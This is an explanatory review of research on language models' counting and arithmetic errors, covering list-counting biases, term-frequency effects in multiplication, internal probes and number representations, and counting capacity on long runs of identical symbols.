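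Some newer models still favour certain numbers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports round-number errors in counts of long runs of identical items. *RepProbe* (2026) asked models that process video to count repeated actions. For numbers from 1 to 20, the frequency of each answer correlated with the frequency of its number word (r = 0.41). The number 10 made up 13.7% of the answers and 12 made up 7.6%, both more than their share.

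But when the researchers compared the probabilities two of these models gave to the words "one" to "twenty", the most probable word was "fifteen" for one model and "eighteen" for the other, whatever the true count. "Eighteen" is much rarer in English than "ten", so frequency doesn't explain why the second model ranked it highest.

### Seven models and the same 1,300 lists

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues compared seven models on the same lists in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (September 2026). Three were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The others were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, OLMo 2 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, and R1-Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. All seven came out between mid-2024 and March 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what the best models of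 late 2026 can do. However, their weights are public, so the researchers could look for the count inside them.

Each prompt asked how many items were inside a pair of brackets and told the model to return only one integer. The lists had 3 to 15 items and came in five versions: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages mixed together, and random strings of consonants and digits. There were 20 lists for each length in each version, for a total of 1,300 prompts.

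Two common explanations for counting errors concern the input. One is that tokenisers split items into confusing pieces, and the other is that attention has to spread over more items as a list grows. Both suggest that different models should fail in similar ways, making more errors on longer lists and on lists with more tokens.

The models' errors didn't fit that description. With common words, Qwen 32B counted all 20 ten-item lists correctly, but only one of the 20 eleven-item lists. It got 15 twelve-item lists right, five thirteen-item lists, 17 fourteen-item lists and no fifteen-item lists. For eleven items it almost always answered 12, and for fifteen it mostly answered 14. Qwen 14B, R1-Distill and Gemma also did much better on even lengths than on odd ones. Llama and OLMo nearly always answered too low on common words, and OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-sized numbers.

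The table averages the published results over all five versions, which together have 100 lists of each length. The last column shows each model's most common wrong answer across the full test.

| Model | 9 items | 10 items | 11 items | 12 items | Most frequent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 29% | 60% | 20% | 70% | 12 |
| Qwen 32B | 52% | 88% | 23% | 83% | 12 |
| Qwen 72B | 62% | 79% | 62% | 80% | 12 |
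| R1-Distill | 22% | 54% | 33% | 75% | 12 |
| Gemma 27B | 23% | 62% | 10% | 13% | 10 |
| OLMo 32B | 29% | 12% | 40% | 13% | 11 |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 31% | 69% | 18% | 11 |

Each model was relatively accurate on the number it most often gave by mistake. A prior over answers would produce this pattern, as with GPT-4 and 30. Gemma's spike at 10 also fits the idea that models are biased towards common numbers. But OLMo and Llama were much better at 11 than at 10, although 10 is far more common in text, and Qwen 32B tended to answer 14 for fifteen items, although 15 is usually the more common number. These models are biased towards certain answers, but those answers are often not the most common numbers.

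Language models behave similarly when they can choose freely. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a vegetable or a mountain. Answers that are common in text were somewhat more popular overall, but the most common word among the answers was the most popular choice in only 14 categories. For example, "carrot" was far more popular than "potato", the more common word. A model can therefore give an answer high probability for reasons other than its raw frequency, so a corpus count may be a poor guide to the model's actual prior.

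Rare items did not make lists harder to count either. All seven models were more accurate on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each string took about four times as many tokens. Qwen 32B scored 92% on random strings and 70% on common words. So more tokens per item don't necessarily make counting harder, though random strings may also be easier to tell apart.

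Other unfamiliar lists were much harder. Qwen 32B averaged about 45% on lists that mixed several languages. The number of tokens doesn't explain this drop, because in the published eleven-item examples, a mixed-language list took 21 tokens and a list of random strings took 49.

Most of the errors disappeared when the prompt told the models to list the items one by one before giving the total. Ait Hou and colleagues tried this with Qwen 32B, Gemma and OLMo, and all three were right at least 97% of the time on both even and odd lengths. These models could evidently carry out a counting procedure if they wrote down the steps. R1-Distill reasoned before answering the original prompts, but its accuracy still differed by 39 percentage points between even and odd lengths above nine.

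### The count inside the model

Models that count correctly when they list the items might not form a count when they answer directly, or they might form one and then write something else. To find out which, Ait Hou and colleagues gave each model 520 lists of common words and recorded its internal activity at the position where it was about to answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple model, to predict the true count from this activity and tested it on lists left out of its training.

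For lists that a model miscounted, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time. Qwen 32B never gave the right answer for lists of fifteen common words, but its probe was right for 93% of them.

Later processing must therefore turn a readable count into a wrong answer. On a list of eleven items, the researchers made Qwen 32B begin its answer with the digit 1 and measured the probabilities for the next digit. The model gave 88.5% to 2 and 11.1% to 1, the correct digit. The middle layers had favoured the correct digit, but later layers reversed this.

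This result complicates the Bayesian account. In the calculation for 29 letters, the common answer came out as most probable because the evidence was uncertain. Here a simple probe could extract the right number from the model's activity most of the time, so the model had better evidence than it used in its answers.

This signal may not be a count. In the published examples, each common word is a single token, so the answer comes later in the text when the list has more items. The probe may be detecting that position instead of a tally. A model could also use position to answer correctly, but only on lists where every item takes the same number of tokens.

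The signal also doesn't behave like a counter that rises by a fixed amount for each item. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen 32B's activity for lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, its predictions levelled off at about 10 and it was never right. When they left out only one length between 11 and 14, so that the probe had trained on both shorter and longer lists, it was right more than 70% of the time at the missing length.

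The models that favoured even numbers also didn't share one internal fault. In the Qwen models, reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward layer corrected 20% of the 32B model's errors at lengths 11, 13 and 15, and 25% of the 14B model's. In Gemma, the same kind of change corrected only about 6%. Even in Qwen 32B, the change broke more answers (182) than it fixed (84).

### Checking OLMo's training text

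OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Ait Hou and colleagues could compare the model's errors with the text it learned from. They counted how often each integer appeared in a sample of 50,000 documents and correlated this with OLMo's accuracy at each list length. The correlation was 0.66 over all lengths but −0.12 for lengths of 8 and above.

The first figure could reflect either frequency or the size of the numbers, because small numbers are both more common and easier to count. The second figure covers the lengths where OLMo makes most of its mistakes, and at those lengths it was no more accurate on the more common numbers. Raw integer frequency therefore doesn't explain why OLMo did better on eleven items than on ten.

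The check can't rule out every effect of frequency, even for OLMo. With only eight lengths, a correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.76 to 0.64. On common words, OLMo scored 0% at seven of those lengths, so there is almost no variation in accuracy to explain. The range from 8 to 15 also contains few numbers that stand out in frequency from their neighbours, whereas McCoy and colleagues' range included all the multiples of ten up to 100. The OLMo result is therefore compatible with a real frequency effect in GPT-4.

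How often an integer appears in text is also a weak guide to how often OLMo's training involved counting to it. The researchers also checked the preferred and rejected answers from a later stage of OLMo's training and found no excess of the number it favours. They acknowledge that they never found a statistic in the training documents that explains this bias.

Changes during training are stronger evidence that pretraining frequency isn't the whole cause. After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, OLMo's wrong answers on common words were mostly 5, 6 and 4. Only 7% were the mid-range number that later became its most common wrong answer. That share had risen to 28% by the end of the later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Both versions of the model had learned from the same pretraining text, so the number frequencies in that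 text can't explain the change by themselves.

Qwen 32B was already biased toward even numbers after pretraining. On lists of common words with more than nine items, the gap between even and odd lengths was 47 percentage points. Instruction training widened it to 77 points.

Training after pretraining can also reverse a frequency effect. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models problems such as drawing a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones. The probability a model gives each colour should match that colour's share of the marbles. In all eight models that had only been pretrained, the probabilities were further off when one number was much more common in text than the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. In the chat versions of the same models, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to −0.55, so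 in some, a larger difference in frequency went with more accurate probabilities.

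## Arithmetic and how often the numbers appear in training text

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy with its training text more directly in arithmetic than in list counting. A problem such as 24 × 18 consists of numbers, so they can search a corpus for 24, for 24 near 18, or for the whole product, and compare how often these occur (the term frequency) with the model's accuracy. The intended rule is also clear, because long multiplication works the same way for 87 as for 24.

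### Common and rare numbers in GPT-J

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and two smaller models called GPT-Neo. All three are now mainly of historical interest. They suited the study because their developer, EleutherAI, had published both them and the Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection they were trained on.

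The models did eleven tasks. Two were addition and multiplication, and two more used the same problems with # in place of the operator, so the model had to infer the operation from solved examples. The other seven required converting units of time, such as hours into minutes. In the arithmetic problems, the first number was below 100 and among the 200 most common in the corpus, and the second ran from 1 to 50.

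The researchers summarised the effect of frequency as a performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the rarest tenth, so it must have got at least 77.6% right for the most common and at most 22.4% for the rarest. On addition it scored 88.2%, with an accuracy gap of 16.8 points. When the researchers instead counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer, the multiplication gap rose to 89.9 points.

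Even the rare numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, the dataset GPT-J was trained on, but the Pile may include few of the particular products.

### What else differs between common and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the gap in accuracy, and the size of the numbers could also explain it. Each multiplication task had 5,000 problems and 50 second numbers, so there were 100 first numbers and only about ten in each tenth. Small numbers are the most common in text, so the common tenth is probably mostly numbers like 2, 5 and 10, and the rare tenth numbers like 87 and 93. Multiplying by 87 takes more steps than multiplying by 2. A program that did long multiplication with a small chance of error at each step would therefore also be less accurate on the rare tenth, even with no training text.

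Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 add to the problem because they are both unusually common and easy to multiply by. Tokenisation may matter too, because larger numbers have longer products, which are more likely to take several tokens.

The comparison between 24 and 23 is more informative. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when the first number was 24, the more common of the two, and their difference in size can hardly explain that gap. But 24 also has many more factors than 23, so this pair alone can't show that frequency caused the gap. A stronger test would compare many common numbers with their neighbours on both sides, as McCoy and colleagues did with lists.

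One task, converting decades into years, was an exception. With eight solved examples, GPT-J did it with 99.6% accuracy and no gap. When converting years into months, which means multiplying by 12, its accuracy was 45.4% and the gap was 55 points. To turn decades into years, a model only has to put a zero on the end, so GPT-J may have found a rule that works for both common and rare numbers. However, the gap has to disappear as accuracy approaches 100%, whatever method the model uses. With only two examples, accuracy on decades into years was 76.5% and the gap was 38.8 points.

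Writing the same sums in digits and in words also holds magnitude constant. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) did this with 13 models. Their median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English number words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. The size of the numbers can't explain this drop. Sums in Italian words are presumably much rarer in training text than sums in digits, which would fit a frequency effect, but differences in how the words split into tokens could also contribute.

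Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in text embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers for uses such as search. This is weak evidence against a frequency effect because the researchers inferred each number's frequency from the model's weights instead of counting how often it appeared in a corpus. The 13 models also averaged only 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so any advantage for frequent numbers would be hard to detect.

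### Multiplication in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026), which reported GPT-5.2's bracket and parity results, also tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on every product from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. Sato counted how often each problem appears in C4, the web collection McCoy and colleagues used, and correlated that count with whether the model answered correctly. For the zero-error horizon, a problem's size is the larger of its two numbers.

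The fifth column below is calculated from Sato's error counts. If a model has accuracy p and no two problems have the same frequency, the correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)). The correlation reaches that limit when every problem the model gets wrong is rarer than every problem it gets right.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Zero-error horizon | Correlation with frequency | Highest possible correlation | Wrong by 10, 20, … or 100 |
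|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 58% of errors |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 86% |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 90% |

Sato interprets these trends as a shift from memorisation to arithmetic rules as models grow. The correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.04, but much of that fall was unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right has few errors left to correlate with anything. As a share of the highest value possible at each model's accuracy, the correlation falls from 31% to 18%. Frequency still seems to matter less in the larger models, but the change is much smaller by this measure.

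The remaining correlation may not be due to frequency either. Small products are both more common and easier, and this analysis doesn't separate the two effects. C4 is also only a stand-in for Qwen's training text.

The horizon gives information about where the errors fall, which accuracy does not. If the 72-billion model's errors were scattered at random, the chance of getting all 1,764 products up to 42 × 42 right would be about one in 130 billion. The errors must therefore be concentrated among larger numbers. Long multiplication would produce that pattern, because larger numbers need more steps and carries. But so would a memorised table that was complete for small, common products and incomplete beyond them.

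Comparisons between neighbouring horizons are also unreliable. Sato tried five wordings of the question, and the horizon ranged from 33 to 46 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 40 to 45 for the 72-billion-parameter model. With one wording, the 32-billion model did better. The smallest model's horizon was 0 with one wording, because it answered 2 to 1 × 1, and 10 with another.

### Scattered errors and carry errors

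A wrong answer can give a clue to how the model produced it. A model that recalls each product individually could write almost anything when its recall fails. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 42 to 1 × 21, perhaps because it confused the problem with 2 × 21.

Errors in long multiplication follow a more regular pattern. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it needs no carry and is easy to get right. A mistake in a later column changes the answer by a multiple of ten. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986, an error of 20. The last column of the table shows that such errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

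This inference has a weakness, because a model could get the last digit right without long multiplication, by using a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits. Combined with a rough estimate of the product's size, the table would produce errors of 10, 20 or 30 without any carrying. Even for the smallest model, which Sato takes to rely on memory, 58% of errors were of this kind. If wrong answers were spread evenly within 100 of the right one, only about 10% would differ from it by a multiple of ten.

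In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined the wrong digits in models' answers. If a carry is off by one, the next digit is also off by one, so an even digit becomes odd or an odd digit becomes even. Qwen3.5-2B, a newer small model, got the tens digit wrong in 3,542 of 16,991 multiplication problems. In 92.7% of those cases, the wrong digit and the right one were both even or both odd, compared with 44.4% if the wrong digit were chosen at random. Most of these errors therefore did not come from a carry that was off by one.

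Sato's example of 34 × 29 fits this finding, since the tens digit changed from 8 to 0. By contrast, GPT-5.2's first multiplication error looks like a simple carrying mistake. It answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414, so the hundreds digit was off by one.

The pattern also varies between columns and models. In Qwen3.5-2B's two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one. Small Llama and Gemma models matched the parity of the correct tens digit no more often than chance, though they got fewer than 30% of the problems right and may have been close to guessing. An error that is a multiple of ten is therefore good evidence that a model worked out the last digit separately, but weak evidence that it did long multiplication.

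Addition provides stronger evidence for an imperfect procedure. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model makes a fractional estimate of the carry into each column, then rounds it down to a whole number. If the digits to the right add up to 15, the estimate is about 1.5, which still rounds down to 1 after a little noise. If they add up to 9, the estimate is 0.9, and the same noise can push it over 1 and produce a false carry. Errors should therefore cluster where a column adds up to 9 or 10.

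Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found many errors of this kind in leading models from 2025. They gave each model 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most mistakes were borderline carries or misalignments, in which the model shifted one number sideways before adding. These two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

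Errors at borderline carries, in columns whose digits add up to 9 or 10, behaved largely as if they were independent of one another. A random 50-digit sum has about ten such columns, so a 2% chance of error at each would leave about an 82% chance of a correct answer.

Term frequency can't explain why these models fail on one long sum and succeed on another, because a random 50-digit number almost certainly never appears in the training text. Tokenisation explains part of the difference. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes, and the model was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so it sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones.

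Frequency may still influence which wrong digit a model writes. Shao and colleagues tested six open models on seven kinds of problem whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often, and the models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and the first wrong digit in an answer was even more likely to be small. Disabling a few neurons in the later layers reduced the bias and corrected some of the errors, so these neurons contribute to the bias. But the researchers did not retrain a model on text with a different mix of digits, so the link to the training text remains a correlation.

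### A bag of heuristics

Sato's contrast between memory and procedure leaves out a third possibility. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four models, including GPT-J, and concluded that the models combine many internal rules, each of which supports the right answer for only some inputs. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers first located the parts of Llama 3 8B that do arithmetic by replacing a component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measuring how much the answer's probability changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The feed-forward layers from about the middle of the model onwards then build up the answer at that position. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers were enough for good performance, and 91% of them responded to a pattern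 that the researchers could describe.

The researchers' running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose there are three other neurons, where one responds to even results, another to results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a third to results between 140 and 165. These three are invented, but the researchers did find rules based on ranges and on remainders.

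| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 | 140 to 165 | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 156 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 163 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |

No single rule identifies 158, but it is the only number that meets all four. Each rule can be applied without knowing the answer. Both 226 and 68 are even, so their difference is even. They leave remainders of 1 and 3 when divided by 5, so their difference leaves a remainder of 3. Rounding them to 230 and 70 gives an approximate answer of 160.

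A small number of such rules can cover many problems. Ten rules for the last digit and 100 rules for ranges of ten numbers would identify any answer from 0 to 999, whereas a table of all the additions with answers in that range would need about 500,000 entries. The rules would work on sums that never appeared in training, so good performance on new sums doesn't show that a model has an algorithm. But the rules don't help with answers outside their ranges. A neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180 is no help with an answer of 1,158, while the steps of long subtraction are the same for larger numbers.

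Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching off neurons. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the problems that heuristic covers, and by less on other problems. The remaining heuristics presumably kept accuracy from falling further. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

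The researchers also asked why the model gets some problems wrong. On average, these problems had more matching heuristics than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected fewer. But the heuristics added slightly less to the right answer's score. Similarly, the bracket models of Rai and colleagues had parts that favoured the right answer, but too weakly.

It is debatable how far the bag differs from an algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, based on a small exploratory analysis, that some of these neurons belong to circuits that each handle one digit position. A neuron for a remainder after division by 5 might be part of a units circuit, and a neuron for results from 200 to 290 part of a hundreds circuit. If this is right, the model's method is closer to column arithmetic than the word "bag" implies.

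One model also reuses addition across tasks, which suggests it has learned something more general than a list of sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the mechanism involves 28 neurons in a single layer. Even with the shared mechanism, the model got only 65.3% of the month questions right, compared with 97.2% of plain additions.

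Nikankin and colleagues studied four models that write numbers up to some limit as single tokens, and they used only problems whose answers fit in one token. Models that write one digit at a time may work differently. The study also did not compare the heuristics with term frequencies. Training might strengthen the heuristics that apply to common numbers, which would help explain GPT-J's performance gap, but nobody has shown this.

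### Periodic number representations

To use rules about even numbers and last digits, a model needs information about those properties. It starts by converting each token into an embedding, a learned list of numbers. As Ni points out, nothing in the embedding layer's design places 10 between 9 and 11, so the model has to learn any such order from text.

Many models do learn a regular pattern for the numbers from 0 to 999. Their embeddings of these numbers contain components that rise and fall like waves, and the strongest repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A wave that repeats every two numbers can separate even from odd, and one that repeats every ten can help identify the last digit. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that a few such waves account for much of the number embeddings, but not to a comparable degree for the embeddings of other word pieces.

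Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to read a number's value from its embedding and tested them on numbers left out of the training. A probe designed to detect wave patterns was almost always right for nearly all the models, and outperformed probes based on a straight line. The embeddings therefore follow a pattern that extends to numbers the probe has not seen, rather than being a set of unrelated entries.

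Imprecise embeddings explain only some arithmetic errors. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of the addition errors involved a number that the probe misread, but in Llama 3 8B none of the subtraction errors did. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those four embeddings to fit the pattern cut the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. Rarity probably doesn't explain the misreadings of 0 and 4, which are very common numbers. Waves aren't essential for accurate addition, since OLMo 2 32B barely has them and still got 99.95% of additions right.

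The waves can even come from term frequency alone. Round numbers are common in text, so a graph of how often each number appears peaks at every multiple of ten. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer on ordinary text and another on the same text with every number replaced by a random one. Each number stayed as common as before, but its context no longer carried any information about it.

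The waves looked almost the same in both models. But on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, a probe for the last digit scored 85 on the original model and about 0 on the altered one. An LSTM trained on the original text had an even stronger wave at a period of ten, but its probe also scored about 0. A visible wave therefore does not show that a model has usable information about last digits. Several kinds of context contributed to that information. The probe still scored 45 when each training sequence contained at most one number, and 29 when the researchers swapped numbers between texts, which broke their link to the surrounding words. Because the researchers changed the training text and retrained the model, these results are causal evidence, while those from GPT-J and Qwen2.5 are correlations.

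In the original model, the probe scored 96 for telling even from odd, higher than its score for the last digit. This fits Qwen3.5-2B's tendency to write a wrong tens digit with the correct parity, although the two results come from different models.

Training on addition alone can also produce usable waves in a model's representation of numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models only on sums. When the numbers had up to nine digits and took several tokens, probes for periods of 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. When every number fitted in one token, the probes stayed near chance. In base 15, the readable periods became 3, 5 and 15. Both the task and the number system therefore shaped what these models learned.

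Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked frequency to how models internally represent facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They measured how well a single linear formula could approximate the way the model gets from country to capital. The quality of this approximation had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the paired names appeared together in training. It was consistently high once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, or about 2,000 times in GPT-J. In OLMo, this was true no matter how early in training the pairs reached that average.

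How often two names appeared together mattered more than how often each appeared, which had correlations of 0.66 and 0.59. If arithmetic works similarly, the millions of times a number like 87 appears would matter less than how often it appears with a particular partner and their product. The larger gap that Razeghi and colleagues found for numbers that appear near the correct answer is consistent with this. But a model can learn a capital only if it is in the training text, while a model with a general rule for multiplication could work out a product it had never seen.

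## Counting long runs of identical items

A row of identical letters has no distinguishing feature except its length, so a model has very little to recognise or look up, unlike in a multiplication problem, whose numbers may have appeared together in its training data. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Dai and Fan asked 205 language models to count the letters in such rows. Their prompt asks how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as `a, a, a, a` and tells the model to return only one integer. The models could not run code or use other tools.

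The test began with one item and added one at a time, with one question at each length. It normally ended once the model was clearly wrong more often than right, and the upper limit was 3,000 items. Many of the models can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and Dai and Fan tested those models both ways, which gave them 296 measurements.

### Fitting the counting capacity

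A model's first mistake is a poor guide to where its counting ends. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model got a longer row right after its first mistake. Sato's zero-error horizon would have stopped at that first slip. Dai and Fan instead define counting capacity as the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. They mark each answer right or wrong and look for the best place to cut the record in two, using this formula:

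log-likelihood = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (m − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here k is the number of lengths up to the cut and m is the number beyond it. The model was right on c₁ lengths in the first group and c₂ in the second, so p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/m. The capacity is the cut with the highest log-likelihood among those with p₁ above one half and p₂ below it. It is valid only if its log-likelihood exceeds that of a single success rate for all lengths by more than ln n, where n is the number of lengths tested.

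Suppose a model is right on 49 of the first 50 lengths and on 5 of the next 50. A cut at 50 has a log-likelihood of about −21, compared with −69 for a single rate of 54%. The improvement of 48 is far more than the required ln 100 (about 4.6).

Only the exact number counts as right. A model that narrowed each answer down to four numbers and guessed among them would have less than one chance in a thousand of looking reliable over 49 lengths. The fitted value can still differ by 20% to 30% between scans of the same model, so small differences between models mean little.

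### Near-perfect counting, then collapse

Every model whose scan gave a clear result lost count. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median model failed after using 0.045% of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a capacity of 317. Apart from a few isolated errors, it gave the exact number at every length up to that point. Five more scans around the boundary put the capacity between 328 and 341. In those scans combined, accuracy was last at 80% or above at 313 items and first fell to 20% or below at 345.

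Accuracy drops much more sharply than it would if Claude Fable 5 had a small, constant chance of losing track at each item. If that were the case and it reached 50% accuracy at 330 items, its accuracy would already be below 80% at 107 items and would still be above 20% at 760. Instead, whatever method it uses works almost perfectly up to a certain number of items and then stops working.

Newer models count only a little further than older ones. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023, though there were only four of them, and 56 for those released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window grew about eighty-fold, to a million tokens. Some models have a much lower capacity than the ones they replaced. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of 618, Opus 4.7 had 158 and Opus 4.8 had 133.

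Larger models tend to have higher capacities, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 103 models whose size is public. Models with higher capacities also tend to complete longer tasks, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That correlation was still 0.74 after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability, but it is based on 24 models and doesn't show that counting itself matters for long tasks.

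### Answers that are exactly 100 off

Many of the wrong answers miss by one to five items. Beyond roughly 100 items, some answers are instead off by a round number, often exactly 100 or 50. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest case. In one scan, 47 of its 56 answers past its boundary were wrong, and 32 of those were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was correct in 49 of the 56 answers.

A model that only estimated the row's length would get the last digit right about one time in ten. Gemini must therefore have tracked part of the count accurately and lost a hundred along the way. This didn't happen while it was writing the final number, because the same error was common when Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words or as separate digits. Gemini typically writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before answering, so it may have dropped a hundred while adding up groups there. Gemma 4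 26B, a smaller Google model that answered without reasoning, made a similar error. Its most common wrong answer was exactly ten too low.

Other errors look like guesses. Answers that are off by more than ten items cluster at certain round numbers, whatever the true count. List counting shows a similar bias toward particular answers, but here the bias appears mostly once the model has lost count.

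### Changing the symbol or the separator

The models' capacities depended on which symbol they had to count and on what separated the items, whereas a person who can count 89 commas can also count 89 full stops. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 encodings, each a combination of a symbol and a separator. The table shows the capacities of seven of the models with four of the encodings.

| Model | a, with commas | Chinese character, with commas | a, with spaces | a, with section signs (§) |
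|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 84 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

A counter that added one for each item, whatever the item was, would have the same capacity in every column, so these models must be using something tied to the particular text. The number of tokens per item explains only about 1% of the variation within a model. The rarity of the symbol doesn't explain it well either, because Claude Sonnet 5 loses most of its capacity on section signs and Gemini 3.7 Flash loses almost none.

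The choice of model accounts for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the encoding for only 6%. The remaining 18% combines random variation between scans with effects specific to one pairing of model and encoding, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's trouble with section signs. The model's share is so large partly because typical capacities range from 12 to 295 across the 16 models. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, the model accounts for 39% and the encoding for 30%.

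### Why written reasoning rarely helps

To see whether keeping a written total helps, Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Individual models gained or lost:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
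| Claude Sonnet 4 | 382 | 290 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 15 | 30 |

In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning version reached its 8,192-token limit before wrong answers could establish its capacity. Quadrupling the limit moved the median change only from zero to one item, though ten of the 16 pairs still gave no clear result.

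The likely reason is that a written total helps only if the model can match it to the right item. A person counting coins can push each one aside, but a model can't move or mark the items in its prompt. If it writes "37" after counting the 37th `a`, that letter still looks the same as the 38th. Continuing from the right place requires the number of letters already passed, which is the count the model is supposed to produce.

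Using distinct items removes this difficulty. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count up to 20 distinct records scattered through long passages. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. In the two models they examined most closely, some attention heads focused on the next record as the model listed them. Without reasoning, attention spread over many records at once. In one of the two, Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier could read the running count from the model's internal activity 98% of the time when the model listed the records, but only 46% when it didn't.

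Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 identical items, but it correctly followed chains of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another, so length alone isn't the obstacle. Each link in these chains has a name that the model can write down and find again.

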